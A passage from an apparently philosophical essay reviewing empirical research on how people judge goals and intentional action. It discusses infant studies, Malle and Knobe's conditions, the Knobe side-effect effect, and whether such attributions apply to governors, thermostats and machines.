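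The infants had already seen the jump many times. If they had only been reacting to an unfamiliar movement, they should have looked longer at the straight path. They seem instead to have expected the circle to take the shortest route available. The original report, *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), concludes that infants identify a goal from the way an agent reaches the same end by different paths, a property Braithwaite called plasticity. Plasticity may therefore lead people to see a goal in something's behaviour, even if Bedau is right that it is not enough for the thing to have a goal.

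It is less clear that the infants credited the small circle with an intention. The 1995 report argues that they did, because they could work out the most rational action in a new situation. But the looking times also fit a simpler interpretation, in which the infants predicted the straight path from the position of the large circle and the absence of an obstacle, without supposing that the small circle wanted or believed anything.

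*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports that some theorists thought infants recognise goals by the way things move. Self-propelled motion is an obvious candidate for such a cue. But looking-time experiments suggest that infants at first attribute goals even to things that do not move by themselves, though they soon come to expect things with goals to be self-propelled.

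### Five conditions for acting intentionally

Someone running for a bus has a goal, but if she treads on another passenger's foot, she probably does not do so on purpose. In *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, Malle (1997) reports that he and Joshua Knobe asked participants to judge whether each of 20 described behaviours was intentional. The participants agreed closely, and giving them a definition of "intentional" made no difference. Malle and Knobe then asked people to define doing something intentionally. The answers mentioned a desire, a belief, an intention and awareness of what one is doing.

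A third study, about a man who flips a penny and wants it to land on heads, added skill to the list. Participants could accept that he intended to get heads. They said he had done so intentionally only if there was enough evidence that he had learned how. According to Malle, people therefore call a behaviour intentional if the person has:

- a desire for an outcome;
- a belief that the behaviour will lead to that outcome;
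- an intention to perform the behaviour, which results from the desire and the belief;
- the skill to perform it;
- awareness of performing it.

Chandrashekar (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated this work and also found that participants rated actions as more intentional when they took the perspective of the person acting than when they took an observer's.

Watt's governor meets the skill condition, if reliably steadying an engine counts as skill, but it does not seem to meet any of the others, unlike the man with the penny, who has the desire and the intention but not the skill. A thermostat might do slightly better if McCarthy was right to credit it with a goal and a few beliefs, but it would still lack awareness of what it is doing, because none of those beliefs is about whether the heat is on. The five conditions do not specify what it takes to have a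 desire or a belief, so McCarthy and someone who thinks it absurd to ascribe beliefs to thermostats could both accept them.

Malle also found that people explain intentional and unintentional behaviour differently. One group judged how intentional 20 behaviours were, and another group explained them. The more intentional the first group judged a behaviour to be, the more likely the second group was to give the person's reasons rather than a mere cause (the correlation was 0.93, where 1 is perfect). He then gave participants explanations for two ambiguous behaviours, "Anne drove above the speed limit" and "Vince interrupted his mother". Participants who read a reason judged the behaviour intentional, and those who read a cause judged it unintentional.

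Malle's findings are good evidence that people classify actions much as Anscombe did, by whether it makes sense to ask for the agent's reason. They also suggest that how we describe a machine could affect how others judge it. Someone told that a thermostat turned on the heat "because it thought the room was cold" may be more likely to say it did so on purpose than someone told about its metal strip. This is only a guess, however, because Malle's participants were judging people.

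### The chairman and the environment

In 2003 Knobe published a case that does not fit the five conditions. Some participants read a story in which a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

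Knobe questioned 78 people in a Manhattan park. According to *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Researchers call this difference the side-effect effect. It is puzzling because the chairman's state of mind seems the same in both stories. He knows what will happen to the environment but does not want or intend it, so neither effect should count as intentional on Malle and Knobe's list.

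The result is unusually robust. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two large projects that replicated it. One found a difference of 1.75 standard deviations between the two stories, compared with 1.45 in the original experiment.

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues asked 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population whether the chairman had acted intentionally. In the harm story, 90.5% said he had, compared with 7.5% in the help story. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants gave him an average of 5.2 for blame when he did harm and 2.4 for praise when he helped.

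The effect was weaker among first-generation immigrants and stronger among managers, while personality made no clear difference. At one extreme, the researchers' statistical model predicts that 71% of religiously affiliated immigrant men with young children would call the harm intentional and 43% would call the help intentional. At the other extreme, for non-religious, native-born women in managerial jobs, it predicts 97% and 1%. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude that the effect almost certainly has no single true explanation. This does not follow from the variation alone, because one psychological process could be stronger in some people.

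### Why people call the harm intentional

Knobe thinks moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. On one version of this idea, people call an effect intentional if the agent's attitude towards it is favourable enough, and they require a less favourable attitude for bad effects than for good ones. They therefore call a harmful effect intentional when the agent is indifferent to it, but not a helpful one.

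Fred Adams and Annie Steadman gave a different explanation. In Adams's feedback model, a person does something intentionally only if they intended to do it. Adams and Steadman argued that people do not really believe the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. People call the harm intentional because denying it would sound like excusing him.

In 2021 Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood tried to test Adams and Steadman's explanation by giving people another way to condemn the chairman. They offered the statement that he did not harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly and deserves blame. Participants tended to agree with it, as Adams and Steadman would predict. But Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler point out in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* that people might accept the whole statement because they agree with its second half.

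Sytsma and colleagues asked 67 people to rank four statements about the harm. Of these people, 52% ranked first the statement that the chairman acted intentionally and deserves blame, and 21% ranked first the statement that he acted unintentionally but deserves blame. They then asked 54 other people to rate first whether he was to blame and then, separately, whether he had harmed the environment intentionally. On average, people agreed with both, and no one blamed him while denying that he acted intentionally. This is strong evidence against Adams and Steadman's explanation, because the participants had already blamed the chairman when they answered the second question.

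Sytsma and colleagues also found that when 50 people rated all four statements together, half agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and that he did not harm it intentionally but did so knowingly. The researchers suggest that "intentionally" may have a wide sense, which requires only knowledge and blame, and a narrow one, which requires wanting the effect or choosing it as a means. Adding "but knowingly" may bring out the narrow sense.

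*Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* reports that people rarely call bad side effects intentional when they can choose among several descriptions, and that they distinguish "knowingly" from "intentionally". It concludes that blame does not affect judgements of intentionality. But someone who thinks "knowingly" is the better word may still think "intentionally" is true. The experiments seem to show that people prefer one description of what the chairman did but accept both.

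The chairman knows about the help as well as the harm, so the word's having two senses does not explain the difference between the stories. Edouard Machery proposed that people call a side effect intentional when they see it as a cost that the agent accepts to get a benefit. For example, people say that someone who buys an extra-large drink intentionally pays the extra dollar for it, even though paying it was not the goal. Harm to the environment is a cost, whereas help is not. This proposal explains the drink case, which has nothing to do with morality. But the chairman says that he doesn't care about the environment, so people would have to count the harm as a cost even though he does not.

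Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, propose that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it depended causally on how much the agent wanted it or wanted to avoid it. This dependence must run through the agent's decision in the usual way. Suppose a king's advisers read his brain with a sensor, find that he would like a bridge, and build one without asking him. The bridge depended on what he wanted, but he did not build it intentionally, because he never decided to build it.

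If the chairman had cared about the environment as most people think he should, he might have rejected the harmful programme, so the harm depended on his attitude. He would still have started the helpful programme, so the help did not depend on it. This explanation works only if people compare him with a decent chairman. If they imagined one who hated the environment, the help would depend on his attitude too. Quillien and German answer that people's judgements about causes are affected by what is normal, and they found a similar difference between good and bad side effects when they asked about causation.

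Quillien and German's definition also fits cases of deviant causal chains. Philosophers usually assume that the nervous climber's desire to be rid of his companion causes him to let go. But when Quillien and German asked people about such cases, the participants hardly thought the desire had caused the outcome.

On this definition, the engine's owner keeps the engine steady intentionally, because its speed depends on what he wanted when he chose and adjusted the governor. The governor does not do so intentionally, because it has no attitude towards the speed that the outcome could depend on. This matches what people ordinarily say about both.

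### What the chairman controls

The chairman's case is a problem for the view that control alone determines how people use the word "intentionally". He is aiming at profit and, like the sniper whose shot alerts the enemy, would do nothing if the side effect failed to happen, so he controls for neither the harm nor the help. Widening the idea of control to include whatever he could have prevented still doesn't distinguish the two stories, because he could have prevented either effect by rejecting the programme. Any account on which only his control matters must give the same answer in both stories, whereas most people give different answers.

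A control theorist could reply that the theory is about what people do intentionally in a narrow sense of the word. This is reasonable, and the half of Sytsma's participants who agreed with both statements give it some support. But a theorist who makes this reply can no longer claim to explain everything that people call intentional.

The effect matters less for the governor, because nobody is inclined to blame it if the engine's smoke harms the environment. The wide sense of "intentionally" therefore gives us no reason to apply the word to a governor. The people who blame the chairman already regard him as someone who knows what he is doing and could have cared about the harm.

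### Whether people think an intentional act needs an intention

Burra and Knobe (2006) found that people use the word "intention" differently from "intentionally". People say someone has an intention based on what they believe about that person's state of mind, but whether they say the person acted "intentionally" also depends on whether the behaviour is good or bad. This is evidence against the Simple View as a description of how people talk, but not against the weaker claim that every intentional act involves some relevant intention. Critics of the weaker claim have argued that spontaneous and trivial actions need no intention.

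Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021), in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, tested whether ordinary speakers agree with these critics. They gave 197 people in the United States short stories about everyday actions and asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one story, Beth slams on her brakes to avoid a dog, and her lunch falls on the floor. The average rating was 6.32 for "Beth intentionally slammed on her brakes" and 5.94 for the statement that she intended to. The corresponding ratings for making her lunch fall were 1.60 and 1.50.

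In each story, including one in which a man presses whichever of two buttons he feels like pressing, only 1% to 6% of responses called an action intentional but not intended, or the reverse. In a second study, Mele and colleagues asked 231 people whether the person "had an intention to do that right then", in case the earlier participants had been thinking of a plan made beforehand. The results were similar.

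These findings suggest that most people do not reserve the word "intention" for plans and deliberation. Mele and colleagues mention that participants who read so many similar stories may have noticed a pattern and answered accordingly. The stories mostly had no moral significance, so the results do not conflict with what Burra and Knobe found. People seem to apply "intended" and "intentionally" to the same actions unless there is someone to blame.

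In one of the stories, Greg uses his turn signal out of habit and then drives over an empty plastic bag that he notices but doesn't care about. People agreed that he used the signal intentionally, with an average rating of 5.97. Dickinson's tests might well classify the same movement as a habit rather than a goal-directed action, so people don't use the word "intentionally" to draw his distinction. For driving over the bag, the average was 4.38, close to the midpoint, and individual answers varied widely. Greg is indifferent to the bag, as the chairman is to the environment, but driving over it has almost no consequences. When a foreseen side effect has no clear harm or benefit, people disagree about whether it is intentional.

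### Whether people mean it literally

Sytsma and colleagues' participants seem to have meant what they said about the chairman. Heider and Simmel's participants are much less likely to have believed that a piece of cardboard was jealous. One of them called the small triangle "our hero" and regretted missing the exact words of the argument. She was telling a story, as people do when they describe what happens in a play.

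The story was partly Heider's own. According to The Psychologist, he wrote in his 1983 autobiography that he had thought of the small triangle and the disc as lovers or friends, and of the large triangle as a bully who intruded on them. So viewers who saw a bully had recognised what he had in mind. The film is weak evidence for Okasha's suspicion that goals are projections, because a viewer who knows she is watching a story does not mistakenly believe that the triangles have goals.

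When people say that a robot wants to get past them or that a chatbot is trying to please them, they may believe it, or they may be using a convenient description, like the electrician who said that lightning wants to reach the ground. Researchers cannot distinguish between these possibilities by asking only whether the machine "wanted" something. They could instead offer several statements, as Sytsma and colleagues did, such as that the robot wants to get past, that it only behaves as if it did, and that its designers wanted it to. Participants should be able to accept more than one, since people sometimes accept two descriptions that seem to contradict each other.

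Even if people speak literally, they can be wrong. Malle and Knobe (2001) set aside what desires and intentions really are and study only how people use these concepts to interpret behaviour. Surveys are the right way to find out what "intentionally" means in ordinary speech, because its meaning depends on how people use it. A survey could also establish whether people call whales "fish", but not whether whales have lungs. Even if people call something intentional only when they think it has a desire, we still have to decide what a desire is and examine the governor to know whether it has one.
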